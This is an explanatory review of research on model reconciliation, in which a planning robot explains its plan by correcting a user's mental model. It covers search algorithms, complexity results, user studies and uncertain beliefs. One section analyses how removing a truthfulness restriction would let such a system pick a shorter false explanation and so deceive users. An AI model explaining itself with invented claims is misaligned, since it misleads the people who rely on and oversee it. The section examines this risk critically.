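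The program saves some time by prioritizing corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the best plan in the current model. Any other correction leaves the comparison between the two plans unchanged, so the other plan would still be better than the robot's. In tests, this cut the time for one problem in BlocksWorld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks, from 34.7 to 11.7 seconds. It made little difference in two other domains.

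They also measured how the time grew as they removed more preconditions and effects from the user's model in BlocksWorld:

| Differences | Possible models | Problem 1 (seconds) | Problem 2 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.0 | 109.4 |
| 7 | 128 | 7.3 | 600.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 48.4 | 6,849.9 |

On problem 2, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The number of possible models grew 128-fold, but the time grew 376-fold. One likely reason is that the search had to look at larger sets of corrections before it found one that worked. Problem 1 was much easier, so the number of differences alone is a poor guide to how long a user would have to wait.

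The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting with the robot's model and putting the user's errors back in to find the largest set that the user can safely keep. If one set of errors spoils the plan, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. For Fetch, the user can keep error A or error B, but not both, and can't keep error C. In BlocksWorld problems with ten errors, skipping sets in this way meant that the program had to expand between 32 and 128 models instead of 1,024.

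The benefit of computing a minimal explanation depends on the task. In the tests on BlocksWorld and a planetary rover domain, the two models differed in ten ways, and the minimally complete explanations contained one to three corrections. In a logistics domain with five differences, they contained four or five, so the robot could have told the user everything by adding at most one correction.

### A cheaper check and what it misses

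Since the optimality check takes most of the time, the researchers also tried replacing it with three simpler conditions:

- The robot's plan works in the corrected model.
- The plan has become cheaper than it was in the user's original model, or the plan that the user expected no longer works.
- Every action in the plan does something that a later action or the goal needs.

Correction A meets all three conditions for Fetch, since the user's three-action plan no longer works and tucking now makes moving possible. But the conditions don't rule out a third plan with a lower cost than the robot's.

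This risk appeared in the published results on two of the logistics problems, where the approximate method returned three corrections in 36 seconds and the exact method returned five in 95 to 100 seconds. If the smallest complete explanation has five corrections, an explanation with three can't be complete, and a user who accepted those three could still have found a better plan than the robot's. On the BlocksWorld and rover problems, the approximate method returned explanations of the same size as the exact method's but saved almost no time.

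### How hard the problem is

Researchers did not establish how hard the basic problem is in theory until 2022. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) prove that, for tasks in which every action costs 1, deciding whether there is an explanation with exactly *k* corrections is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

This class is one step up from the better-known class NP. A problem is in NP if someone who claims that the answer is yes can support the claim with evidence that a program can check quickly. For model reconciliation, the obvious evidence would be the corrections themselves. But a program can't check them quickly by any known method, because it has to make sure that no shorter plan works in the corrected model. The question therefore has two layers:

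*There is* a set of *k* corrections such that, *for every* shorter sequence of actions, that sequence fails to reach the goal.

The robot's plan must also work in the corrected model, but that is easy to check. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ have the form "there is … such that for every …", and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. To prove that model reconciliation is this hard, the researchers show how to turn any logical formula of the same form into a model reconciliation problem. The corrections stand for the "there is" part, and the possible shorter plans for the "for every" part.

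The problem would be trivial if the explanation did not have to be the smallest. The robot could always give an explanation by stating all the differences, which a program can list in time proportional to their number.

Researchers generally believe that problems in this class are harder than those in NP, though nobody has proved it. If so, no efficient translation can turn every model reconciliation problem into a single ordinary logic puzzle that SAT solvers handle. However, the result concerns the worst case and is little guide to how hard the problem is for a robot with three differences to consider. The result also suggests a new method, which is to write the problem as a formula with both layers and give it to a solver for such formulas, first for *k* = 0, then for *k* = 1, and so on.

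### Finding corrections with logic

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2020) had already presented a faster method for a related problem. It represents what the agent and the user know as two collections of logical statements. The agent's statements imply a conclusion that the user's don't. The task is to find the fewest statements the agent has to pass on so that the user can draw the same conclusion.

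Their worked example uses letters, but it is easier to follow with some invented facts. A robot wants to convince its user that a parcel is in the lab. The robot knows five things:

1. The parcel is in the lab or the store.
2. If it is in the store, the light there is on.
3. The light in the store is off.
4. If it is in the store, the door there is open.
5. The door of the store is closed.

The user knows only statement 3. The program proposes an explanation, looks for what is missing from it, and tries again:

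- It first proposes telling the user nothing. The parcel could then be in the store. Statements 1 and 5 wouldn't change that, so any successful explanation must include 2 or 4.
- It proposes statement 2. The parcel could now be somewhere else entirely, and adding 4 and 5 wouldn't change that. Any successful explanation must therefore include statement 1.
- It proposes 1 and 2, the smallest kind of set that meets both requirements. Together with the user's knowledge that the light is off, they prove that the parcel is in the lab.

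The method takes its name from the hitting set, a set that contains at least one member of every group on a list. The program never has to try every combination of statements, because each failure rules out many at once.

For planning, the conclusion to prove is that no plan reaches the goal in fewer steps than the robot's. Vasileiou and colleagues encode the actions and facts at each step as logical variables and use existing solvers for most of the computation. They compared their method with the 2017 search on twelve problems. When they removed several preconditions and effects from every action in the user's model, the older search reached the 25-minute time limit on all twelve, while their method took between 0.2 and 136.5 seconds. When the models differed less, the two were often about equally fast, though on one BlocksWorld problem their method took 125 seconds and the older search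 took 9.5.

*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* points out that the two methods don't solve quite the same problem. The logical version mainly adds statements to what the user knows, and removes a user's statement only if it contradicts the agent's. But a user may wrongly believe that an action has an extra, useful effect. That belief may not contradict anything, yet it can create a shortcut in the user's model that remains until someone corrects it. The planning tests couldn't reveal this weakness because the researchers created the users' models only by removing things from the robot's.

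The paper's other objection is that Vasileiou and colleagues first make sure that the plan works and then deal separately with whether it is the shortest. The Fetch example shows why the two can't be separated. Correction B, that moving requires crouching, stops the robot's own plan from working in the user's model, even though it rules out every three-action plan and so seems to prove that four actions are necessary.

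### Turning explanation into a planning problem

*Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, June 2026) translates the whole problem into forms that existing planners can solve. In Stackelberg planning, a leader acts first and tries to make it impossible for a follower to reach a goal. In the paper's translation, the leader makes up to *k* corrections to the user's model and then carries out the robot's plan in it. The follower wins by showing either that this plan failed or that a shorter one reaches the goal. If the follower can't win, the leader's corrections are a valid explanation.

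For Fetch with *k* = 1, a leader who chooses correction A can carry out all four actions, and the follower can't deliver the block in three actions. A leader who chooses B loses, because the robot's plan fails at "move". This version therefore checks both conditions together. The program keeps two copies of the facts, so the leader's actions don't change the follower's starting state.

The other translation uses fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, in which an action can have several possible outcomes and a solution has to succeed whichever ones occur. After the corrections and the robot's plan, the program adds a series of steps in which any action might occur. A solution exists only if none of the resulting shorter sequences reaches the goal. This amounts to checking every shorter sequence, and the number of possibilities at each step grows with the number of actions in the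 task.

Both translations deal only with differences in the starting facts, but a designer can express some other differences in that form. For example, the designer can rewrite "moving requires a tucked arm" as "moving requires a tucked arm if rule 1 is in force". Whether rule 1 is in force then becomes a starting fact on which the two models differ.

Sreedharan and Bercher tested four methods on 100 problems from four standard domains, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The table also gives the average time for the first BlocksWorld task and for the largest task from Zenotravel, a domain about air travel, which has 12,512 possible actions:

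| Method | Problems solved | First BlocksWorld task | Largest Zenotravel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg planning | 100 | 1.5 s | 328 s |
| Blind search through models | 100 | 10.9 s | 50 s |
| Hitting sets | 70 | 1.4 s | None solved |
| Non-deterministic planning | 18 | 215 s | None solved |

Stackelberg planning was clearly the better of the two translations, but it beat blind search on only 10 of the 20 tasks. Sreedharan and Bercher think blind search did well because the explanations were short, averaging between 1 and 3.6 corrections. They also changed only five facts in each user's model, so there were at most 32 models to search. These results don't show which method would be best with ten differences, the number at which the 2017 search took almost two hours. More differences would probably favour Stackelberg planning, which did better on the BlocksWorld tasks, where explanations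 were longest.

### What the method takes for granted

The most obvious assumption is that the robot has an accurate list of the user's beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head". The mental model is the robot's estimate of what the user believes, written in the same format as the robot's own model. If the estimate is wrong, the robot may correct a belief the user never held and miss the one causing the confusion. Later methods allow for uncertainty about these beliefs.

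The method also assumes that the user plans as well as the machine, but nobody can find the best of several thousand delivery plans in their head. A user who plans less well might accept a correction and still not see why the plan is optimal. They may also need fewer corrections, because they would never have thought of the seemingly better plan that the explanation rules out.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest accepting a plan whose cost is within some margin δ of the cost of the best plan in the user's model. This would suit a user who doesn't notice small differences in cost. But with any margin above 1, Fetch wouldn't have to explain anything, because its plan has only one more action than the user expected, even though the user noticed that action. A margin also doesn't help users who can't work out the consequences of a correction and would need to see the alternative plan as well.

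Finally, the method treats the robot's model as the standard even though it may be wrong. Vasileiou and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent's knowledge is correct and complete. Sreedharan and colleagues don't, but they note that a robot can only explain its decisions in terms of what it takes to be true. Suppose an engineer fits Fetch with a heavier base that lets it move safely with its arm out, but nobody updates its model. The user knows about the new base and asks why the robot still tucks its arm. The robot replies that moving requires a tucked arm. If the user believes it, the plan becomes optimal in their mental model, so the explanation passes the test even though the user was right.

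The test therefore measures whether a belief agrees with the robot's model, not whether it is true. A correction is still useful if the user treats it as a claim about the robot's model, because it shows exactly where that model differs from the user's. The engineer could read "moving requires a tucked arm" and know what to fix. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by saying that the user may negotiate instead of accepting the correction. But their algorithms change only the user's model, so a robot would need another method to learn from the user.

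### Why the robot may not invent corrections

The definition lets the robot add a statement to the user's model only if the statement is in the robot's own model, and remove one only if it isn't. The test for success doesn't require this restriction, and if a designer dropped it, the same search could return any false statement that made the plan look optimal.

Suppose a security robot takes the longer of two corridors because its goal includes photographing the doors there. The user doesn't know about the photographs and asks why it didn't take the shorter corridor. The robot could truthfully explain that photographs are part of its goal, or falsely claim that the shorter corridor is blocked. Either correction alone makes the plan optimal in the user's model, so testing for optimality doesn't distinguish them. If the truth took three corrections and a lie took one, a program looking for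 the shortest explanation would choose the lie.

Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the restriction would allow a planner to deceive people with explanations "that it knows are not true". They see serious ethical concerns but also an interesting research problem, particularly in white lies. The 2022 complexity paper lists generating such lies as possible future work, with the same objective and only the restriction removed. A system that can explain its plans by model reconciliation would therefore need little change to lie about them, and users would have to trust its designers or check the corrections against the robot's actual model.

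The restriction prevents false statements, but the robot can still leave the user with false beliefs. After the one-line explanation, Fetch's user still thinks tucking the arm leaves the torso where it is, and might put something fragile underneath it. The explanation was true and complete in the technical sense, because it was designed to justify one plan, not to teach the user how the robot works.

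## A search-and-rescue game that tests whether people understand such corrections

Model reconciliation guarantees that a plan is optimal given the beliefs the robot attributes to its user, but a real person who reads the corrections may not reach the same conclusion. In 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies to test whether people do. They reported the results in a follow-up to their original paper, subtitled *An Empirical Study*.

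Both studies take place in a simulated building after a disaster. A robot searches the inside while a human commander directs it from outside. They start with the same blueprint, but rubble now blocks some paths and collapsed walls have opened others. The robot knows about these changes and the commander doesn't. Here is an invented example with four routes to the room the robot has to search:

| Route | Length | On the commander's map | In the building |
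|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | open | blocked |
| Centre | 5 | open | blocked |
| South | 6 | blocked | open |
| West | 9 | open | blocked |

The robot goes south, although the commander expects it to go north. The robot could correct all four entries. A minimally complete explanation would leave out the west route, which is longer than the robot's anyway. The studies also included a modified plan patch, which takes account of one plan that looks optimal to the user, as Sreedharan and colleagues note in their textbook. In this example, the patch would correct the south and north routes. The commander would see that the robot's plan works, but would still think the centre route was shorter.

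### Explaining a plan to a teammate with the wrong map

In the first study, participants played the robot. They saw the true map with a plan on it, next to a teammate's outdated map, and annotated the teammate's map to show that the plan worked and was the best available. Each participant explained 12 plans. Twelve participants could give as much information as they liked, and the researchers asked another ten to give as little as necessary.

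The unrestricted group mostly gave every difference between the maps, while the group asked to be brief mostly gave the minimal set. The researchers had expected even the unrestricted group to leave out irrelevant details. They suggest that people didn't bother to leave them out because the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit. This seems likely, since marking the west route as blocked takes less effort than working out that it doesn't matter.

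The brief group's choice is only weak evidence that people naturally prefer minimally complete explanations, because the group's instructions almost defined one. But it does show that people can often find one by eye on a small map. Few people in either group gave a plan patch, which the researchers attribute to a preference for explanations that rule out the alternatives. However, the instructions had also asked everyone to show that the plan was optimal, which a plan patch often can't do.

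The researchers acknowledge that they primed participants to annotate the maps. Everyone practised on a sample map first, so it isn't surprising that they then explained plans by correcting maps. Participants could also add comments and rate the method, and these responses are more informative. Both groups agreed more strongly that map updates were necessary than that they were sufficient, and the brief group was less confident overall. Some people added explanations of their own:

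- Some compared the cost of the plan with the cost of other routes.
- Some explained only why the plan was better than a particular route the teammate might expect.
- Some left out corrections that the teammate could infer from watching the robot. A commander who has seen the robot go through the south corridor doesn't need to hear that it is open.

The cost comparisons suggest that these participants didn't expect a teammate to work out the best route from a corrected map alone.

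The sample was small and consisted of students who had answered a departmental email. The researchers discarded data from five of the original 27 participants because they had misinterpreted the instructions. Sarwar nevertheless cites these map studies as evidence that users understand model reconciliation explanations and consider them necessary, but the ratings of necessity came from the people who had written the corrections, not from the people who had to understand them.

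### Judging the robot's plans for points

In the second study, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the commander. They knew that their map might differ from the robot's. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could first ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or pass and move on. The scoring was as follows:

| Event | Points |
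|---|---|
| Correct judgement | +50 |
| Wrong judgement | −20 |
| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Passing | 0 |
| Accepting a plan that can't be carried out | −400 |

None of the plans was actually impossible. The researchers included the 400-point penalty to stop people from gambling on plans they didn't understand.

If we ignore that penalty, a player who is right with probability *p* can expect 50*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 20 points. An explanation is worth the 5 points it uses if it raises *p* by more than 5/70, about 7 percentage points. A player who expects an explanation to reveal the right answer should ask for one unless they are already at least 93% sure.

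The researchers also paid bonuses for high scores, up to $10 for 540 points or more. A player who asked for an explanation every time and judged all 12 plans correctly would score 12 × 45 = 540, just enough for the $10 bonus. The game therefore rewarded accuracy much more than it discouraged questions.

Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. They also did well with plan patches, including when the correct judgment was that the plan worked but wasn't optimal. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. The robot never proposed a plan that failed, so the study couldn't test whether participants would trust it too much.

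The plan patches matter because "optimal" was always the right answer after a full or minimal explanation, and was wrong after a plan patch on only some of the maps. The published accounts give the number of these maps as four in one place and five in another. If the three types of explanation were equally common and there were five such maps, "optimal" was wrong for at most 1/3 × 5/12, or about 14%, of the explained plans. A player who always answered "optimal" after an explanation would then have been right at least 86% of the time, so a high overall score is weak evidence of understanding.

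The researchers also judged answers against the corrected map, even where it still differed from the building. In the four-route example, a commander who has heard only about the north and south routes should say the robot's plan isn't optimal, even though it is optimal in the actual building. This is a reasonable test of whether people can draw the right conclusion from corrections.

A more serious problem is that the analysis covers only people who asked for an explanation. The researchers reasoned that those who didn't ask may have had a different map in mind from the one on the screen. But people who asked may also have been better at noticing problems with a plan, and so better at judging it. Unlike Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment, the study had no control group without access to explanations, so we can't tell how much the corrections improved anyone's judgement.

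### Why people didn't ask when they should have

According to the theory, users need an explanation exactly when the robot's plan isn't optimal on their own map. But about 40% of the time, players didn't ask for an explanation of a plan that looked suboptimal on their map, and about a third of the time, they asked about a plan that was optimal on it.

The robot proposed plans of this second kind to avoid having to explain itself, which can take a lot of effort. In a 2018 preprint of the study, Chakraborti and colleagues report that the robot's best plans averaged a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. The plans that the commander would expect needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. If people ask for an explanation of the expected plans anyway, the robot has given up a much better plan and still has to explain itself.

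The researchers think players didn't ask more questions mostly because people have a limited ability to reason about plans. A commander who doesn't notice that the north route is shorter has no reason to question the south route. That is plausible, but some players may have assumed that the robot was right, or wanted to save five points. If growing trust were the reason, people should have asked less often as the game went on, but the researchers found no such trend.

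The unnecessary questions may have been sensible. If a player thought there was a 2% chance that a plan couldn't be carried out, accepting it would lose them an average of 0.02 × 400 = 8 points, more than they would lose by asking for an explanation. The researchers also attribute the questions to the game, which encouraged caution, and add that people may have had trouble seeing that a plan was optimal.

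These rates are only approximate. The preprint reports 40 cases in which the robot proposed the plan the commander would expect, so "a third" means about 13 requests. It also reports 382 cases that required explanations, which can't be right if 27 people saw 12 maps each, for a total of 324 cases. Later versions omit the counts. In the preprint, players also seemed to fall into two groups, one much keener on explanations than the other, so the averages may not describe a typical player.

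Even so, the results are a problem for a method that assumes users can find the best plan in their own mental model. A robot that explains only when asked will miss users who haven't noticed the better alternative, and one that relies on the theory to decide when to explain will sometimes say nothing to a user who is unsure. Sreedharan and colleagues, who republished the studies in their 2021 journal article, propose that the robot also consider how hard it is for a person to analyse a plan and its explanation. Krarup and colleagues avoid assuming that users can find the best plan, because their planner works out the alternative for them.

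People would probably find other tasks harder. The researchers chose a building because anyone can compare routes on a map. Every correction concerned the starting state, such as whether rubble blocked a corridor. A user of the Fetch robot, however, has to combine a precondition of moving with an effect of tucking the arm, and can't see the answer in a picture.

### Corrections that are equivalent only to a planner

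The game also couldn't show whether people prefer some kinds of correction to others. Suppose a robot sends a parcel by truck when its user expected it to go by plane. The user doesn't know any of these facts:

- The plane is at another airport (a fact about the starting state).
- Loading the plane requires a permit that the robot can't get (a precondition).
- Flying would spoil the contents, which have to arrive fresh (an effect).

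Any one of these rules out the plane, so each is a complete explanation with a single correction. A program that looks for the smallest explanation could therefore return any of them.

*Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) compared such equivalent corrections and found that people tended to prefer those about the effects of actions. Perhaps they did so because an effect describes what would go wrong, whereas a precondition only rules something out. This two-page report studied preferences, so it doesn't show that people understand a plan better after hearing about an effect.

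### Giving the explanation in pieces

Another way to make corrections easier to follow is to spread them out. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a user who is busy with a demanding task may not cope with a long explanation given before the robot starts. Their method explains each part of the plan only when it becomes relevant:

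1. It works out which plan the user currently expects.
2. It finds the first action at which the robot's plan differs from that plan.
3. Just before that action, it gives the smallest set of corrections after which the user would expect the robot's plan up to and including that action.
4. It repeats these steps with the user's corrected beliefs until the rest of the plan needs no explanation.

For example, Fetch would pick up the block without comment because its user expects that. It would wait until it was about to tuck its arm to explain that the arm must be tucked for it to move.

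A later correction could make an earlier action look wrong. The exact version of the method prevents this by searching backwards from the robot's model, but that search takes a lot of computation. The researchers therefore used a faster search that goes back and tries again when a conflict arises, so the program must prepare all the pieces before the robot sets off. They also tested a variant that ignores past actions and explains only the next one.

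Another variant allows for several equally good plans. Once Fetch's user knows that the arm must be tucked, they might expect the robot to tuck it before picking up the block. If the order makes no difference, the robot has nothing more to explain, but a program that compares its plan with a single expected plan might keep giving corrections. The variant instead solves two planning problems in the user's model, one without restrictions and one in which the plan must begin with the robot's actions so far. If the two resulting plans are equally good, those actions need no explanation.

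Zakershahrak and colleagues recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to supervise a simulated Mars rover, and kept 94 valid responses. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable while also solving spatial puzzles. The researchers hadn't told them that the rover's storage was limited or that it had to calibrate its camera for each target. They also inserted two random actions that participants were supposed to question. Each person saw one type of explanation:

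| Explanation | Corrections in total | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 5 | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Split up at random | 5 | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| In pieces, for the whole plan so far | 6 | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| In pieces, for the next action only | 5 | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| In pieces, allowing any equally good plan | 3 | 87.2% | 4.9 |

The three groups that received explanations in well-timed pieces were more accurate and questioned fewer actions than the other two (*p* < 0.001 for both). They also reported a lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire (*p* = 0.0068). Splitting the explanation at random made people less accurate than giving it all at the start (*p* = 0.043), so timing seems to matter. Two of the well-timed versions contained at least as many corrections as the explanation given at the start, so the amount of information doesn't explain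 the better results of the well-timed groups.

The three corrections in the last row make the robot's whole plan optimal in the user's model, so they are a complete explanation. A *minimally* complete explanation can't be longer, yet the researchers describe the five corrections given at the start as minimally complete. Their program apparently required the user to expect exactly the robot's plan, which would have made the five-correction explanation longer than necessary.

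The accuracy scores also overstate how well people did. Since 28 of the 30 actions were fine, someone who questioned nothing would have been right 93% of the time, more often than any of the groups. The groups differed mainly in how many good actions they questioned. Assuming that accuracy means the share of the 30 actions judged correctly, we estimate that people who got the whole explanation at the start caught about 1.7 of the two bad actions, and the groups that received well-timed pieces caught 1.4 to 1.6. For example, people who got the whole explanation at the start made about 0.196 × 30 = 5.9 errors. If they caught *h* bad actions, they wrongly questioned 7.3 − *h* good ones and missed 2 − *h* bad ones, so 9.3 − 2*h* = 5.9 and *h* is about 1.7.

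Giving explanations in pieces therefore seems to have made people less suspicious without making them better at catching faults. Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the lower number of questioned actions as greater trust in the robot. Trust is useful if the robot works properly, but a supervisor also has to notice when it doesn't. A correction that arrives just before an action may also suggest to participants that the action is fine, whether or not they understand the reason. The randomly timed pieces didn't give this hint, which could be why they did so badly. Asking participants to judge a new plan without further explanations would have helped to separate the effect of the hint from that of understanding.

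The estimate is rough, partly because the researchers excluded 56 of the 150 participants for failing to identify the inserted actions. But each group kept 18 to 20 of its original 30 members, so the exclusions probably didn't favour one method much over another.

The order of the pieces may matter too. *Reconciling Model Discrepancies in Human Robot Teams*, by members of the same group, describes a program that learns which order people find easiest to understand. An important factor was the plan editing distance, which is how much one plan has to change to become another.

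## Explaining when the user's beliefs are uncertain

To find Fetch's one-line explanation, the program needed a complete list of what the user believed, which a real robot rarely has. Sreedharan and colleagues show how a robot can manage without one in another version of their search-and-rescue task. The robot has to collect data in a damaged building, and it is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs:

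- whether a path near the robot is clear
- whether a path near the destination is clear
- whether the robot can use its hands
- whether it needs its hands to clear rubble

The commander may or may not hold each of the four beliefs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible mental models. The robot has to find corrections that make its plan look optimal without knowing which model she has.

### How likely an explanation is to work

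Sreedharan and colleagues represent all the possibilities in an annotated model. This is an ordinary symbolic model with a second list of possible preconditions, effects, starting facts and goals. Each possible statement *f* has a probability *p*(*f*) that it belongs to the user's mental model. Choosing which of these statements to include gives one completion of the annotated model, so *k* uncertain statements give 2ᵏ completions. The likelihood of a completion *M* is:

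*L*(*M*) = Π *p*(*f*) over the statements included × Π (1 − *p*(*f*)) over those left out

The robustness of an explanation *E* is the probability that it works. To calculate it, the program applies the corrections to every completion and adds up the likelihoods of those in which the robot's plan is then optimal:

*R*(*E*) = Σ *L*(*M*) over the completions *M* for which *E* works

For example, suppose a delivery robot takes a ramp to the next building. The lift would be shorter but is out of order. Crossing the courtyard would also be shorter, but the gates at both ends are locked. The robot is sure that its user doesn't know about the lift. It thinks the user knows about the near gate with probability 0.8 and about the far gate with probability 0.5. If the robot says only "The lift is out of order", there are four cases:

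| Near gate | Far gate | Likelihood | Does the explanation work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User knows it is locked | User knows it is locked | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | Yes |
| User knows it is locked | User thinks it is open | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | Yes |
| User thinks it is open | User knows it is locked | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | Yes |
| User thinks it is open | User thinks it is open | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | No |

One locked gate is enough to rule out the courtyard, so the explanation fails only if the user knows about neither. Its robustness is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9.

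Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two beliefs are independent, and they may well not be. If everyone who knows about the far gate also knows about the near one, the chance that the user knows about neither is 0.2, and robustness falls to 0.8.

### One explanation for every possible model

A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1, so it works for every completion. The robot could make its explanation conformant here by adding "and the far gate is locked". A conformant explanation always exists, because in the worst case the robot can state every difference between its own model and the possible user models. The program looks for the smallest conformant explanation.

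It can't simply find the best explanation for each completion and combine them, because an extra correction can spoil an explanation that already worked, as it did for Fetch.

Fortunately, the program needs to check only two completions:

- The most permissive model makes it as easy as possible to reach the goal. It includes every possible starting fact and every possible effect that makes a fact true. It leaves out every possible precondition, every possible effect that makes a fact false and every possible extra goal.
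- The most restrictive model does the opposite.

An explanation works for all the completions if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected permissive model and can be carried out in the corrected restrictive one. Any plan that works in some completion also works in the permissive model, so if no plan there is better than the robot's, none is better in any completion. A plan that works in the restrictive model works in every completion. The second check is quick because the program only has to run through the robot's plan, not search for a better one.

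In the courtyard example, both gates are open in the permissive model. Once the user hears about the lift, the courtyard is still a shortcut in that model, so the program keeps searching. Adding the far gate to the explanation removes the shortcut. The ramp doesn't depend on either gate, so the plan also works in the restrictive model, and the search ends.

Sreedharan and colleagues compared this method with running a separate search for every completion:

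| Possible models | Separate searches | Two extreme models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 s | 11.1 s |
| 4 | 41.7 s | 37.0 s |
| 8 | 195.8 s | 117.3 s |
| 16 | 936.3 s | 291.9 s |

With 16 models, the new method took 292 seconds instead of 936. With two, it saved no time, because the two extremes are then the only possible models. Its running time still roughly tripled with each additional uncertain belief, so a robot uncertain about ten of the user's beliefs would need a different approach or a user willing to wait much longer.

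The commander's conformant explanation has three parts: the robot can't use its hands, it needs them to clear rubble, and the path near it isn't clear. She already knew that clearing rubble requires hands. The published example is inconsistent about the path, since it also describes her as wrong to believe the path is unusable.

### Asking before explaining

The robot can avoid repeating what the commander knows by asking her first. In the published dialogue, it asks whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. She says yes. The plan is already optimal in all the remaining completions, so the robot has nothing to explain. If she had said no, it would have had to give the full conformant explanation.

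A conditional explanation is a tree in which, at each point, the robot either makes a correction or asks about one uncertain belief. Each question splits the tree into two branches, one for each answer, and leaves one fewer uncertainty in each branch. The program searches for a tree in which, at the end of every branch, the plan is optimal in all the remaining completions.

The usual search algorithm for such trees, AO*, scores a question by adding the costs of both branches, although the user will follow only one. If a question and a correction each cost 1, asking the commander costs 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, and giving her the three corrections straight away costs 3. The standard algorithm would therefore never ask. Sreedharan and colleagues discount the more expensive branch by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

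cost of a question = 1 + (cost of the cheaper branch) + γ × (cost of the dearer branch)

In their tests γ was 0.4, which reduces the cost of this question to 1 + 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, so the robot asks. It would ask whenever γ is below 2/3. But with a discount, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to find the best tree.

The discount also doesn't account for how likely each answer is, even though the annotated model contains that information. If the commander knows about the path with probability *q*, asking leads to 1 + 3(1 − *q*) messages on average, which is fewer than three only if *q* is above 1/3. At *q* = 0.1, the robot would still ask and need 3.7 messages on average. A search that minimised the expected number of messages would avoid this.

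Both kinds of explanation can take a long time to compute, so the researchers also developed an anytime version, which stops at the first explanation it finds. It searches depth-first and makes assumptions about the user's uncertain beliefs. When it finds an explanation that works under those assumptions, it asks the user whether the assumptions are correct. If they are, it gives the explanation; otherwise, it uses the answers to rule out part of the search and continues.

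### Counting questions as well as corrections

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the three methods on 30 problems, ten each from the BlocksWorld, logistics and rover domains. They deleted five random items from the robot's model to create the user's. To create the robot's uncertain estimate of the user's model, they then marked three random items in that model as merely possible. Three of the problems show how much the results vary:

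| Problem | Conformant | Conditional | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld 7 | 5 corrections, 343 s | 3 questions and 1 correction, 495 s | 3 questions and 3 corrections, 27 s |
| BlocksWorld 4 | 2 corrections, 11 s | 1 question and 2 corrections, 129 s | 9 corrections, 22 s |
| Logistics 9 | 6 corrections, 1,719 s | 3 questions and 4 corrections, 1,535 s | 3 questions and 1 correction, 22 s |

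The researchers' conclusion that conditional explanations are shorter whenever possible is true only if we count just the corrections. The conditional method gave fewer corrections than the conformant one on 17 of the 30 problems and never gave more. But users also have to answer the conditional method's questions. Counting these, it needed more messages than the conformant method on 19 problems and fewer on only four. On average, users dealt with 3.7 messages from the conformant method, 4.6 from the conditional method and 4.7 from the anytime method.

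Adding the two together may overstate the effort that questions require, since answering yes or no could be easier than absorbing a new fact about a robot. Answering could also be harder, if users have to work out what they believe about a precondition they've never considered. The researchers didn't test any of these explanations on people, so we don't know which is true. They argued that the explanations have the same properties as those in their user studies and differ only in how the robot estimates the user's beliefs, but the participants in those studies never had to answer a robot's questions.

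The anytime method has the clearest advantage because it finished every problem in under 30 seconds, while each of the others took up to half an hour.

### One explanation for several people

The same program can explain a plan to several people with different beliefs. It builds an annotated model that marks a statement as certain if everyone believes it and as possible if only some people do. A conformant explanation for this model works for everyone.

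In one example, the robot has to collect tools from a teammate inside the building before it gathers its data. The teammate and the commander outside both have the wrong map, and each expects a different plan. The commander thinks the robot will go to the teammate. The teammate thinks he should go most of the way to the robot, and that the robot will then take a long detour. The robot plans to meet him on its way to the destination. Three corrections explain this plan to both of them. Two fix errors they share, and the third is that a path is clear, which only the commander already knew.

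A shared explanation gives a team common ground, and the researchers warn that separate explanations may conflict and confuse people. Tailoring an explanation to each person takes more computation and communication but avoids telling people what they already know.

The two-model check can also be too cautious with a group. Suppose one user of the delivery robot knows only that the near gate is locked, and another knows only that the far gate is locked. Each knows enough to rule out the courtyard, so "The lift is out of order" is a complete explanation for both. But each gate is marked as possibly open in the annotated model, so both are open in the permissive model. The program would therefore add a correction that neither user needs, since only someone who believed both gates were open would need it.

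Robustness also means something different for a group. An explanation that works for 90% of the possible models of one user will probably work for that user, but one that works for 90% of the people in a group leaves the other 10% confused.

### Saying too much and too little

Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that redundant corrections may annoy users and reduce their trust in the robot. Besides asking questions, they suggest penalizing uncertain corrections so that the search prefers those the user is sure to need. When an explanation has to include an uncertain correction, a program could also use the probabilities to choose the one the user is more likely to need. In the courtyard example, mentioning either gate completes the explanation, but the user already knows about the near gate with probability 0.8 and about the far gate with probability 0.5. The far gate is therefore the better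 one to mention, although a search that only counts corrections treats them as equal.

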